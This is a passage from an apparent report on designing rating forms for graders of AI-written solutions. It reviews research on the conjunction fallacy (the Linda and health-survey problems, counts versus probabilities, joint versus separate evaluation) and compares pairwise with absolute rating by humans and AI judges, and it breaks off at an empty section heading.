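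The choice matters more when a team wants to use the count to measure confidence in the solution on the screen. The nearest evidence comes from research on overconfidence, people's tendency to be surer of their answers than their accuracy justifies. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that overconfidence disappears when people estimate how many of their answers are correct instead of the probability that a particular answer is correct. They attribute this to the two judgements having different reference classes. A person can be right about how many of 50 answers are correct and still be too sure of each one. Accurate counts for a group of solutions would therefore not guarantee accurate confidence in any single solution.

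A team could remove the vagueness by defining the group as 100 solutions that the same system writes to the same problem. It could then generate the solutions, have experts check them and compare the graders' estimates with the true number. But that number measures how well the system does on the problem. A grader who finds a division by zero in step 3 has learned something specific to the solution she is grading, and she can't record it in an answer about all 100.

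## Making it visible that one set lies inside another

According to the nested-sets hypothesis, which builds on Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, counts help because they show that one group lies inside another. If so, a probability question that shows this equally well should help just as much, and a question about counts that hides it should help much less. The designer of a rating form could then keep asking for percentages, as long as the form showed graders which set lies inside the other.

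### Where the hypothesis comes from

Much of the evidence for the hypothesis concerns a different mistake. In a well-known problem, one in 1,000 Americans has a disease, a test always detects it, and 50 in 1,000 healthy people also test positive. About 51 in every 1,000 people therefore test positive, and only one of them is ill, so a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Few people find this answer when the problem gives only probabilities.

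In *Frequency illusions and other fallacies*, Sloman, Over and colleagues (2003) compared three versions of this problem. The first gave brief statements of chance about a single American. The second described 1,000 people and asked how many of those who tested positive had the disease. The third asked for a chance, but it spelled out the groups as fully as the second did and told readers to imagine testing a random sample of Americans. People did significantly worse with the first version than with either of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other.

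Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, describe two further results of this kind. Evans and colleagues (2000) found that counts helped less when the text gave the false alarms as 1 in 20 instead of 50 in 1,000, so the figures no longer shared a total. Yamagishi (2003) added a picture of a roulette wheel whose areas showed the relative sizes of the groups. People did better with counts than with probabilities when they had no picture, but there was no significant difference when they had one.

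Barbey and Sloman (2007), in *Base-rate respect*, explain such results by two kinds of thinking. Associative thinking relies on similarity and memory, and would favour the feminist bank teller because she resembles Linda. Rule-based thinking takes more effort and can perform simple operations on sets, such as finding the members of one group that also belong to another. Barbey and Sloman think people are good at these operations but can use them only when a problem comes in the form of sets, much as long division works with Arabic numerals but not Roman numerals.

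Other psychologists believe that the mind has a special procedure for counts, perhaps because early humans learned about the world one case at a time. But the five theories that Barbey and Sloman compare all require people to be able to see how the sets are nested. Barbey and Sloman's own theory differs in giving counts no special role. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a review of this research, cites 11 studies in support of calling the benefit of counts a "structural advantage". A later review, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, notes that the two sides agree on much, particularly the importance of subsets.

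A medical test problem requires a calculation, while the Linda problem requires only a comparison, so a remedy for one might not work for the other. Only a few experiments have directly tested the nested-sets hypothesis on conjunction errors.

### Hiding the relation with filler items

In one experiment, Sloman and colleagues made the relation between the claims about Linda harder to notice by putting seven filler items between the two components and the conjunction. They asked some people for probabilities and others for counts. Neace and colleagues report that the error rates in the two groups did not differ significantly. This fits the nested-sets hypothesis. If counts helped only by avoiding the ambiguous word "probability", they should have helped here too, because "how many" is just as clear in a long list as in a short one.

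The result is hard to reconcile with Fiedler's experiment, in which people also judged eight statements about Linda, five of them fillers, and still made far fewer errors when asked for counts. However, Fiedler compared counts with ranks, and some of that advantage came from asking for a number rather than a rank. It may also matter whether the fillers separate the claims or appear elsewhere in the list. On a rating form, a grader might judge step 1 near the top and the whole solution at the bottom, with a dozen questions in between. Asking for counts may do little to prevent conjunction errors on such a form.

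### Giving every version a reference class

Neace and colleagues suspected that the advantage of counts came from the reference class, which the standard probability version lacks. They ran five experiments with a total of 819 introductory psychology students. Each student answered one version of the problem, which had only three claims to judge and no fillers.

In the first three experiments, every version referred to "100 women who are like Linda". What varied was the form of the answer:

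| Answer asked for | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by probability | 88% | 82% | 79% |
| Probability from 0% to 100% | 56% | 71% | 60% |
| Number of women | 57% | – | 56% |
| Number in the form "… out of …" | – | 33% | 36% |

The percentages are the shares of students who made a conjunction error. In Experiment 1, students who estimated probabilities did as well as those who gave counts, as the nested-sets hypothesis implies. In Experiment 2, however, students made far fewer errors with counts than with probabilities, a statistically significant difference.

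Neace and colleagues changed the answer form for counts between the two experiments. In Experiment 2, students filled in two blanks, "… out of …", for each group of women. Experiment 3 included both forms, and the blanks reduced errors from 56% to 36%. Neace and colleagues think the blanks helped students notice that they were dividing up a single group.

The wording of the claims had also changed. In the form without blanks, students read "Linda is a bank teller" and had to say to how many of 100 women this statement applied, which is odd because the statement is about Linda. In the form with blanks, they filled in how many out of how many "are bank tellers". The improvement may therefore have come from the blanks, from describing groups instead of Linda, or from both.

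### With and without a reference class

Experiment 4 is the most direct test of the hypothesis, because it varied both the form of the answer and the presence of a reference class. Each of the 193 students saw one of six versions. Students given a reference class either estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, or judged the probability that a woman chosen at random from the 100 was a bank teller. The versions without a reference class mentioned no group of a definite size.

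| | Ranks | Probabilities | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reference class | 74% | 33% | 31% |
| Without a reference class | 71% | 68% | 60% |

The reference class roughly halved errors both among students who estimated probabilities and among those who gave counts. Without it, counts had no significant advantage. Students who ranked the claims made just as many errors with a reference class as without one. Neace and colleagues do not know why, but they mention Sloman and colleagues' suggestion that ranking forces people to choose between claims. If a form asks graders to rank claims by probability, adding only a sentence about 100 similar solutions is therefore unlikely to help much.

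The similarity of 33% and 31% is only weak evidence that probabilities and counts work equally well, because each version had only about 32 students. Experiment 5 provides stronger evidence, because it compared the two forms again with 182 students. It used groups of 50, 100 and 279 women in case a total of 100 had made probabilities unusually easy. Overall, 42% made the error with counts and 41% with probabilities, and the number of women made no significant difference. A large advantage for counts is unlikely under these conditions, but a modest one is still possible.

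### Fewer errors without the rule

Neace and colleagues checked whether people who avoid the error have noticed that one group contains the other. They asked students in Experiments 2 and 4 to explain their answers, and two raters who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the explanations.

In Experiment 2, only 15 of the 108 students described the right kind of reasoning, which was about how the groups were related. Two of these 15 had given counts, although the students who gave counts made the fewest errors. In Experiment 4, about 17 students who ranked the claims cited the conjunction rule, compared with about 10 who estimated probabilities and three who gave counts. Students who gave counts were more likely to mention the 100 women and less likely to say that they had judged by resemblance.

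These explanations are imperfect evidence, because students wrote them after answering. Of those who cited the conjunction rule in Experiment 4, 31% had broken it in their answers. One participant wrote that there can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, and added, "I didn't think of that earlier". Still, asking for counts seems to make people less likely to judge by resemblance but no more likely to state the rule. A grader who gives consistent counts on one form may therefore have learned nothing that would help her on a form that asks for a single score.

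### The conflict with the Salzburg result

Neace and colleagues' low error rate for probabilities seems to contradict Hertwig and Gigerenzer, who found that 67% of students in Salzburg made the error when asked for a probability, even with a reference class of 200 women. The exact wording explains some of the disagreement:

| Claim that students judged | Errors with probabilities | Errors with counts |
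|---|---|---|
| Neace and colleagues, Experiments 1 to 3: "Linda is a bank teller", as applied to 100 women like her | 56–71% | 56–57% |
| Neace and colleagues, Experiments 4 and 5: a woman chosen at random, or how many of the women, are bank tellers | 33–44% | 31–46% |
| Hertwig and Gigerenzer: Linda, drawn by chance from 200 women, or how many of the 200, are bank tellers | 67% | 13% |

The table leaves out the form with two blanks and the versions without a reference class. In both laboratories, more than half of the students who estimated probabilities made the error when the claim named Linda, and well under half did when it referred to an unnamed woman from the group. The 67% is therefore not far from what Neace and colleagues found with similar wording. Mentioning a group at the start may help little if the question then returns to one named person whose description the reader still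 remembers clearly.

This comparison is between experiments, and neither team varied the name on its own. It is also consistent with both explanations of why counts help. Neace and colleagues can point out that errors fell to 33% with the word "probability" still in the question. But Hertwig and Gigerenzer could reply that "the probability that a randomly chosen woman is a bank teller" can hardly mean anything except a proportion, so this wording removes the ambiguity they blame for the error.

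The results for counts conflict as well. When the size of the group was not stated, only 16% of Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students made the error, but 60% did in the corresponding version by Neace and colleagues. Both versions told students to imagine women like Linda and asked how many of them were bank tellers. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's Salzburg form, however, had a second blank for the total, so students had to think of a number of women before they could answer. The version by Neace and colleagues had no such blank, and they found that people seldom invent a total of their own. Only two of the students who gave counts without a reference class mentioned one. One had used a census figure of about three million people, and the other said a total would have been useful.

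The second blank may explain the difference, but so may the language or the students. Chance may also explain it, since each version had only about 25 to 30 participants. Settling this would require varying the word "probability", the naming of an individual and the request for a total one at a time, in groups several times as large.

### Pointing out the relation in words

Tversky and Kahneman had less success with several ways of telling people that one claim includes the other. When they added the phrase "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the broader claim, 57% of students still wrongly rated the conjunction higher, only 16% rated it lower, and the rest gave both the same rating.

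In another test, they gave 58 students two arguments and asked which was more convincing. The correct argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but some bank tellers are not feminists, and Linda could be one of these. The other was that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller because she resembled a feminist more than a bank teller. Although the correct argument made it explicit that one set lies inside the other, 65% of the students preferred the argument from resemblance.

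A similar choice between arguments worked much better for the bet on sequences of coloured die rolls. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students an argument that the longer sequence could never appear without the shorter one, 76% accepted it over an argument from resemblance. They attribute the difference to the fact that betting on a game of chance makes people think about when each option pays. Students who had to find the relation themselves did badly even when it was easy to see. When the longer sequence was the shorter one's five colours followed by a green, 63% of 59 students still bet on it.

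People can also notice the relation and still make the error. In interviews after the simplest versions of the Linda problem, students without training in statistics had generally seen that one claim included the other, but did not think this decided the question. One of them accepted the conjunction rule and explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Tversky and Kahneman compare them to a young child who expects the amount of water to stay the same when it is poured, but still trusts the impression that the taller glass holds more. Such people need a reason to let the rule override their impression, and making the inclusion easier to see may not give them one.

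Describing groups may work better than reminding people of the rule because it makes it easier to see that one set lies inside another. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people appreciate the rule more readily when claims describe classes of individuals rather than properties of one individual, although the two are logically equivalent. In their health-survey problem, they asked what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. When the problem specified a survey of 100 men and asked "how many", 25% of 117 students did so. The percentage version already described a class of men, so mentioning a class was not enough to prevent the error. The second version both stated the number of men and asked for a count, and the experiment does not show which change mattered more.

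### Teaching people to draw the sets

A diagram can show the relation more directly than words, but people may not think to draw one. In Experiment 2, Neace and colleagues told students that they could use a diagram when explaining their answers, and none of the 108 did. Anyone who wants graders to use a diagram will probably have to provide one or teach them to draw it.

Agnoli and Krantz (1989), in *Suppressing natural heuristics by formal instruction*, took the second approach and trained people to represent such problems with set diagrams. They concluded that teaching an alternative strategy can suppress the habit of judging by properties such as resemblance. Their training is more specific than a statistics course because it teaches a procedure for the relation that people overlook. A team could adapt it for graders. Truong (2022) has already adapted the training for a master's thesis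 at York University, reprinting and modifying the original materials.

Training of this kind may have an advantage over a diagram on the form, because graders could apply it to questions that have no diagram. But they would have to recognise, in the middle of a proof, that they were judging nested claims. This is easier to see in the short conjunction problems that the training materials were written for.

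### A display for two steps of a solution

The simplest nested claims about a piece of reasoning are "step 1 is right" and "steps 1 and 2 are both right". Suppose a system solves word problems about speed and distance by turning the text into an equation in step 1 and solving the equation in step 2. A grader has read one solution and is unsure of both steps.

The form shows a square of 100 dots and explains that they stand for 100 comparable solutions, in which step 1 also sets up an equation and step 2 solves it. The grader then answers two questions:

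1. "In how many of the 100 solutions is step 1 right?" She enters 80, and a frame appears around 80 of the dots.
2. "In how many of the 100 solutions are steps 1 and 2 both right?" She enters 60, and a smaller frame appears inside the first.

The 20 dots between the two frames are solutions with the right equation but a mistake in solving it. A grader overlooks these cases if she gives the combination a higher number than step 1. If she had entered 85 for the second question, the inner frame would not have fitted inside the outer one, and she would have seen the problem without knowing the conjunction rule.

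The wording follows the versions of the Linda problem that produced the fewest errors. It states a total, uses the same total for both questions, and refers to "solutions" instead of returning to "this solution". If a project needs probabilities, the form could ask for the probability that a solution chosen at random from the 100 has step 1 right. In Experiment 4, a question of that type worked about as well as asking for counts.

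The designer could instead ask, "Of these 80, in how many is step 2 right as well?" An answer of 60 means that step 2 is right in 75% of the solutions where step 1 is right, so both steps are right in 60% of all solutions. If the form accepts nothing above 80, graders cannot enter a higher number for both steps than for step 1 alone. However, this limit also hides misunderstandings. A grader who would have written 85 may now write 80, which implies that step 2 is right whenever step 1 is. During a trial, the second answer should be left unrestricted so that the team can see how often graders answer above 80.

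The frames compare the combination only with step 1. Step 2 can also be right when step 1 is wrong, if the system correctly solves an equation that does not fit the problem. A two-by-two table includes these cases:

| | Step 2 right | Step 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Step 1 wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The 60 solutions with both steps right are among the 80 with step 1 right and among the 70 with step 2 right, so 60 cannot exceed either total. Stegmüller and colleagues recommend a table like this for explaining the Linda problem, though they did not test it on that problem. In their example, 5% of the women are bank tellers and 1% are feminist bank tellers, and the reader only has to compare two cells. The drawback for graders is that they must also consider solutions in which step 1 is wrong, which may be hard to imagine and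 which many projects have no use for. The frames need only two numbers, so they are better for judging how far from the beginning a solution can be trusted.

Either display may help graders less than the Linda experiments suggest, because a grader can check the equation in front of her, while the students had only a few sentences about Linda. A count out of 100 cannot record an error in one particular solution, so the form also needs a separate place to mark a step as definitely wrong. It should ask for numbers only when the grader is unsure.

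## Showing the detailed and the plain claim side by side

A rating form can show two nested claims to the same grader together (joint evaluation), or show them to different graders or at different times (separate evaluation). In experiments, joint evaluation has sometimes prevented most conjunction errors and sometimes made no difference. It might help because only someone who sees both claims can notice that one contains the other.

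### A long list can hide the pair

In their main study, Tversky and Kahneman could compare the two arrangements because each participant judged two people, Linda and Bill. Bill is described as intelligent but unimaginative, good at mathematics and generally lifeless, so he sounds like an accountant and not at all like someone who plays jazz. For one person, participants ranked all eight statements, including both the conjunction (for Bill, "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby") and its components. For the other, they ranked the five fillers with either the conjunction or the components, but not both. The physicians' problems followed nearly the same plan.

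The table gives the average ranks of the conjunction and of its less fitting component, with 1 as the most probable.

| Who judged, and what | Joint: conjunction | Joint: component | Separate: conjunction | Separate: component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained students, Bill | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Graduate students with some statistics, Bill | 2.6 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Graduate students with some statistics, Linda | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
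| Doctoral students in decision science, Bill | 2.6 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Doctoral students in decision science, Linda | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Physicians, five patients | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Seeing both claims did not bring the conjunction below the component in the joint columns. The gap between them hardly changed, and for the physicians it was slightly wider. In 88% of the students' direct comparisons, the conjunction ranked above the component. Someone ranking a list can place each statement by how well it fits the description, and probably never compares these two with each other.

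Most untrained students still chose the feminist bank teller even when the fillers were removed and only two options remained. Removing the fillers may have helped people who already knew some statistics. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two claims on a nine-point scale, 36% made the error. The error was far more common among untrained students using the same scale and among the doctoral students who ranked the long list. The groups and tasks differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that knowing the rule helps little unless the form makes the pair easy to spot.

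### Counts work better when people see both claims

Joint evaluation reduced errors much more when the question asked for counts. In the health-survey problem, 25% of students asked for counts made the error when they answered the question about heart attacks first. The rate fell to 11% when the combination of age and heart attack came first. Perhaps people who have just estimated the smaller group start from that number and add the younger men.

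Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, predicted that asking for counts would no longer reduce conjunction errors if nobody saw both claims. They tested this by asking Stanford students for estimates about 1,000 women like Linda, which the students gave by choosing one of 11 ranges of numbers. Most students who judged both claims obeyed the conjunction rule, but when separate groups judged one claim each, the estimates were higher for the conjunction. The median answer in the separate groups was "13–20" for "bank tellers" (33 students) and "more than 50" for "bank tellers and active feminists" (31 students). Everyone also judged the number of high school teachers, as a filler.

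Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people use resemblance even to estimate counts, then adjust their answers if they see that one group contains the other. In their view, separate evaluation shows how people judge when nothing reminds them of the conjunction rule, while joint evaluation shows whether people follow the rule or the resemblance when the two conflict. They said that objecting that no single person in the separate-evaluation groups had made a mistake was like rejecting a drug trial because no patient had taken both drugs.

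They were answering the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who had argued that such errors disappear when people judge frequencies. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that he had never claimed that all errors disappear, and that he had proposed models of when frequency judgements are and are not valid.

Even in joint evaluation, 36% of the Stanford students broke the conjunction rule, about twice the rate that Hertwig and Gigerenzer found when people wrote down their own numbers. The filler, the ranges or the ambiguous "and" may have contributed to the higher rate.

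Ordinary rating work is closer to separate evaluation. Kahneman and Tversky note that even one person's judgements can count as separate evaluations if they are far enough apart in time or space. Putting two questions on different pages of a long form may therefore be no better than giving them to different graders.

### Opponents run an experiment together

Ralph Hertwig thought the ambiguity of "and" could explain the difference between the separate groups. In an experiment in Munich, he asked groups of 30 students to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description. Their average estimate was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". For "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", which cannot mean two groups added together, the average was 125.

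Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to test their dispute jointly, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which people estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. All three used separate evaluation, so nobody judged both the conjunction and a component. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed mainly about the clumsy phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig expected it to remove the error because it would be hard to read as two groups. Kahneman expected the error to remain because the phrase still brings to mind a woman who resembles Linda.

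Participants also judged James, a rebellious former student from a family of artists. His likely component was "artists" and his unlikely component was "Republicans". The table shows the average estimates out of 100. The label "and are" marks the clumsy form of the conjunction.

| | Filler items | Linda: bank tellers | Linda: "and are" | James: Republicans | James: "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
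| Experiment 1 | One | 24.6 | 40.2 | 28.9 | 32.0 |
| Experiment 2 | None | 21.4 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| Experiment 3 | Five | 14.3 | 22.8 | 12.7 | 21.4 |

In Experiment 1, with about 108 students in each group, the Linda result for "and are" matched Kahneman's prediction. The estimate was far above the 24.6 for bank tellers and almost the same as for plain "and", at 39.9. But Kahneman had also agreed with Hertwig that "who are" would prevent the error, and it did not. The average for "bank tellers who are feminists" was 34.6, significantly above the estimate for bank tellers. Of the five wordings of the conjunction, only "feminists who are bank tellers", at 27.6, gave no significant error.

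For James, no wording produced an error. Looking back, the researchers noticed that the estimates for his two components were only 12 points apart, whereas Linda's were more than 33 points apart. An added feature cannot raise an estimate much if it is hardly more likely than the original one. The researchers also suspected that the filler items had played a part. James's filler was being unemployed, and the students estimated that this would be true of 55 out of 100 people like him, more than they estimated for artists. Linda's filler, high school teachers, had a lower average estimate than feminists.

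Hertwig therefore proposed leaving out the fillers. In Experiment 2, with about 96 students in each group, the error disappeared for "and are" but remained for plain "and", as he had predicted from the start. The averages for plain "and" were 30.4 for Linda and 42.7 for James. Kahneman then proposed using five fillers and telling students to rank all six groups before estimating their numbers. In Experiment 3, with about 40 students in each group, the error returned for both Linda and James, and it no longer mattered whether the wording was "and" or "and are".

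### Why filler items might matter

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that a filler makes people compare the descriptions. In Experiment 1, about two-thirds of the students gave numbers for the filler and the other group that added up to 100, although the instructions did not require this and the two groups did not cover all 100 women. A student who divides 100 women between high school teachers and feminist bank tellers is judging which description suits Linda better, and that favours the conjunction. Errors were more common among students whose numbers added up to 100. In Munich, where Hertwig had found no error for "who are", only a third of the students gave numbers that added up to 100.

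They disagreed about the effect of the comparison. Hertwig pointed out that the average estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 in Experiment 2 to 14.3 in Experiment 3, while the average for "and are" stayed about the same. This suggests that fillers create the error by lowering the estimate for the component, so a researcher could produce or remove the error by choosing different fillers. However, the students in Experiment 3 came from another university and ranked the groups first, so the fillers may not account for the whole drop.

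Kahneman thought that people read a claim more carefully when they see it on its own. Someone with nothing to compare it with may notice that "and are" narrows the group, while someone comparing several groups goes by the overall impression. He suggested ways to check this. The error should return without fillers if people are distracted or in a good mood, and it should shrink with fillers if they have to read each item aloud.

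Hertwig also distrusted separate evaluation in general. He cited Birnbaum (1999), who used it to show that people judge 9 to be larger than 221. Presumably people who see only 9 think of other small numbers, and people who see only 221 think of much larger ones. The same thing could easily happen with a quality score from 1 to 5, because each grader has to decide what to compare the solution with. In these experiments, the estimates seemed to depend on the other items even when people gave counts out of 100, which ought to be safer because a count of 20 women means the same thing to everyone.

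### A larger test without filler items

If Kahneman was right about fillers, a form with a single question might prevent conjunction errors without showing graders both claims. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) retested the arrangement of Experiment 2 with 1,032 Americans recruited online. They registered their plan in advance, left out the fillers, and had more than 250 people in each group, compared with about 96 in the original.

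This time the error appeared for Linda with both wordings. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists". The estimates for the two conjunctions were so close that Chandrashekar and colleagues could rule out all but a very small effect of the wording. The estimate for "and are" was close to the 21.8 in Experiment 2, but the estimate for bank tellers was less than half of the earlier 21.4. The researchers don't explain this drop, but it means that removing filler items does not reliably prevent the error.

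Participants again made no error for James. The average estimate was 18.4 for Republicans and between 15 and 16 for each conjunction. Chandrashekar and colleagues think James's description may not fit an artist well enough. Participants estimated that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James were artists. They also thought Republicans more likely among people like James than bank tellers among people like Linda. Earlier research had found that the error is most common when one component is very likely and the other very unlikely. Graders may therefore be most at risk of the error when a doubtful answer comes with a very convincing argument, rather than when a solution seems middling throughout.

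In the same study, putting related questions on one page did not make the answers consistent, which is a reason not to rely on people to notice how their answers are related. After judging Linda and James, participants estimated what percentage of Americans, of American women and of American men belonged to the group they had been assigned. For bank tellers, the average estimates were 8.6% of all Americans, 21.5% of women and 9.9% of men. The figure for all Americans has to lie between the figures for women and men, but it was below both. Some participants may have misunderstood the percentages.

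FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications. Its page on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists only the 2021 study and records the outcome as mixed.

The experiments support joint evaluation when the two claims are nested and the question makes this clear, for instance by asking for two counts out of the same group. A long list that includes both claims does not make the nesting clear. Separate evaluation does not reliably prevent conjunction errors, even with counts and unambiguous wording.

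### Comparing two rival answers

Interfaces for rating AI systems already show things side by side, usually two answers to the same question. The grader picks the better one, which is called pairwise rating. In pointwise or absolute rating, she instead scores each answer on its own. Since neither answer normally contains the other, seeing both cannot reveal a conjunction error, though it may affect how much the grader attends to style and detail instead of correctness.

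Whether people rate answers or choose between them changes the results. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. They converted the ratings into choices by picking the higher-rated answer in each pair. For 500 pairs, the two methods agreed only 41% of the time.

That figure makes the conflict look worse than it was. The two methods gave opposite winners in only 14% of the pairs, and in another 45% one method gave a tie and the other a winner. Some disagreement would also have occurred with a single method, because people often disagree with each other. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's pairwise choices agreed with the majority of three others 63% of the time, with half a point counted when only one side called a tie.

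Whether answers were rated or compared still affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues used an AI model's ratings to train one program to pick the best of 64 answers, and the model's pairwise choices to train another. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference system, the program trained on choices won 45% of the time and the program trained on ratings won 39%. When people rated the answers instead, the advantage disappeared.

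The study's evidence on surface detail is inconclusive. In the pairwise choices, the preferred answers were not longer on average than the rejected ones. According to the abstract, people rated denser answers higher but cared more about accuracy when comparing answers. But in an example from the text, people comparing answers preferred one for its density, while people rating answers marked it down for the same reason.

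### Comparison makes people more consistent

Later studies of human raters mostly favour comparison because it produces more agreement between raters. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) examined judgements of beauty. The rank correlation between each rater and the group as a whole ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 when raters compared pairs, and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items separately. One likely reason is that raters don't need to use a scale in the same way when they compare two items. In the separate scoring, average scores ranged from 2.3 for the harshest rater to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of scores at the very ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%.

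*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports the same advantage for eight people who judged how well captions described images. Their comparisons agreed more with each other, and with the scores already in the dataset, than their direct ratings did. The participants also worked faster when comparing. Comparison has been used for longer in schools, where it has made teachers' marking of written work more consistent and accurate, according to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025).

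Consistency is a weaker reason to use comparison for grading reasoning than for judging pictures. If a fluent but invalid proof impresses every grader, they will agree and be wrong. To find out whether comparison makes style influence graders more, researchers have to vary an answer's style while keeping its content fixed. The three studies of pictures, captions and Alpaca's answers did not do this.

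### Comparison makes AI judges easier to distract

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) did make such changes in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, but the judges were AI models. They first recorded which of two answers a model preferred. Then they had the losing answer rewritten to be more confident, more complex and technical, or more flattering. The rewriting instructions forbade changing any facts, even to correct mistakes. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, its preference had flipped for a reason unrelated to content.

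Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases with pairwise choices and in 9% with absolute scores from 1 to 7. The results were similar for all three kinds of rewriting and for all four judges, which were small and large versions of the open models Llama and Qwen.

A low rate of flips could just mean that absolute scores are too coarse to register any difference. To check this, Tripathi and colleagues used answers to questions with three formatting instructions, such as how many paragraphs to write. A computer could verify whether an answer followed them. When two answers followed every instruction, absolute scores tied in 85–93% of cases and pairwise choices in only 2–7%. When one answer broke an instruction, both methods usually found the better answer. But when the faulty answer also sounded more confident, pairwise choices became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or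 two instructions. The accuracy of absolute scores hardly changed.

When Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama models to rank three answers and then replaced one of them, the order of the other two reversed in 7–17% of cases, although neither had changed. The filler items in the Linda experiments may have influenced people in a similar way, even though they had no logical connection to the claims being judged.

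Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scores for judging correctness. Their evidence supports this for AI judges that check formatting, but they did not test judgements of reasoning, and their models were much weaker than those of 2026. For human judges, there is good evidence that comparison improves agreement, but these studies give no evidence that it reduces the influence of surface detail. To find out whether a solution is right, a project should therefore ask judges about that solution on its own, and keep pairwise choices for questions of taste, such as which explanation is clearer.

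### A nested pair on a rating screen

A rater who sees only one solution can still judge more than one claim about it. Suppose a system has to find the smallest value of x + 9/x for positive x. In step 2, it uses the rule that the average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product. It follows that x + 9/x is at least 6, and the system checks that x = 3 gives exactly 6.

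The plain claim is that the final answer is right, and the detailed claim adds that the solution uses the rule correctly. A grader who only half remembers the rule may be unsure of both claims. She may still find the detailed one more convincing because a known rule is a good reason for an answer, just as an invasion of Poland made a break in diplomatic relations seem more likely.

Below the solution, the screen could describe 100 solutions by the same system to problems of this kind, all of which use a known inequality in step 2. It would then show these three lines:

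1. "In how many of the 100 does the solution both use the inequality correctly and reach the right answer?"
2. "In how many of the same 100 does the solution reach the right answer?"
3. "Right answer, but inequality used wrongly:"

The grader fills in the first two lines, and the screen subtracts the first from the second to fill in the third. If she enters 65 and 80, the third line shows 15. If she enters 80 and 70, it shows −10, which is impossible for any group of solutions.

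She can fix this by lowering the 80 or raising the 70. Either change makes her answers consistent, but they express different opinions of the system, and the screen cannot determine which is closer to the truth. The screen should let her choose and keep a record of her original numbers.

The detailed claim comes first because that order produced fewer errors in the health survey. Nobody has shown that it reduces graders' errors, and a trial could easily use both orders. The two questions should be next to each other, with no questions about clarity, tone or length between them. If the project also needs to measure which of two rival solutions people prefer, the rival can appear on a later screen, after the grader has entered her counts.

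## Asking for the probability of each component

A form that shows a conjunction next to one of its components leaves out the other. In the example with x + 9/x, the grader never estimates how many solutions use the inequality correctly. Adding a third question to ask for this estimate takes little effort, but the evidence that it prevents conjunction errors comes mainly from one problem, about the health of men in British Columbia.

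### The health-survey problem

Tversky and Kahneman told students about a survey of adult men of all ages and occupations, and asked for two estimates:

1. "What percentage of the men surveyed have had one or more heart attacks?"
2. What percentage "both are over 55 years old and have had one or more heart attacks?"

The average answers were 18% and 30%, and 65% of the students gave a strictly higher number for the combination.

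Other groups received the problem with one or both of two changes. The first was to ask what percentage of the men were over 55 before asking about the combination. The second was to describe a sample of 100 men and ask "how many" instead of "what percentage". The table gives the share of students who made the error.

| | Heart attacks, then the combination | With the extra question about age |
|---|---|---|
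| Percentages | 65% of 147 | 31% of 159 |
| Counts out of 100 men | 25% of 117 | 11% of 360 |

The extra question lowered the error rate by 34 points when students gave percentages and by 14 points when they gave counts. Asking for counts lowered it by 40 points without the extra question and by 20 points with it. In proportion, the extra question removed a little over half of the errors in both formats, and asking for counts removed a little over 60% with or without the extra question. If each change removed the same proportion of errors whether or not the other was present, the two together would leave an error rate of about 12%, close to the actual 11%. A designer who already asks for counts can therefore expect the extra question to help further, at least with problems like this one. The error rate was 31% with the extra question alone and 25% with counts alone, but that difference is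 too small, in groups of this size, to show that counts work better.

These were separate groups of students, so differences between the groups may account for part of the gaps. The students' training also mattered, as only 28% of 62 advanced Stanford undergraduates who had taken at least one statistics course made the error on the original version. Tversky and Kahneman say that counts helped in several similar problems, but they don't mention a second problem in which the extra question helped.

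The right baseline for the health survey in the table is 65%, not the 58% sometimes given. The 58% comes from a different task, in which students chose between two statements about one man. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that the survey included a man called Mr. F. and asked which was more probable: that he had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58% of the students.

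### How the extra question might work

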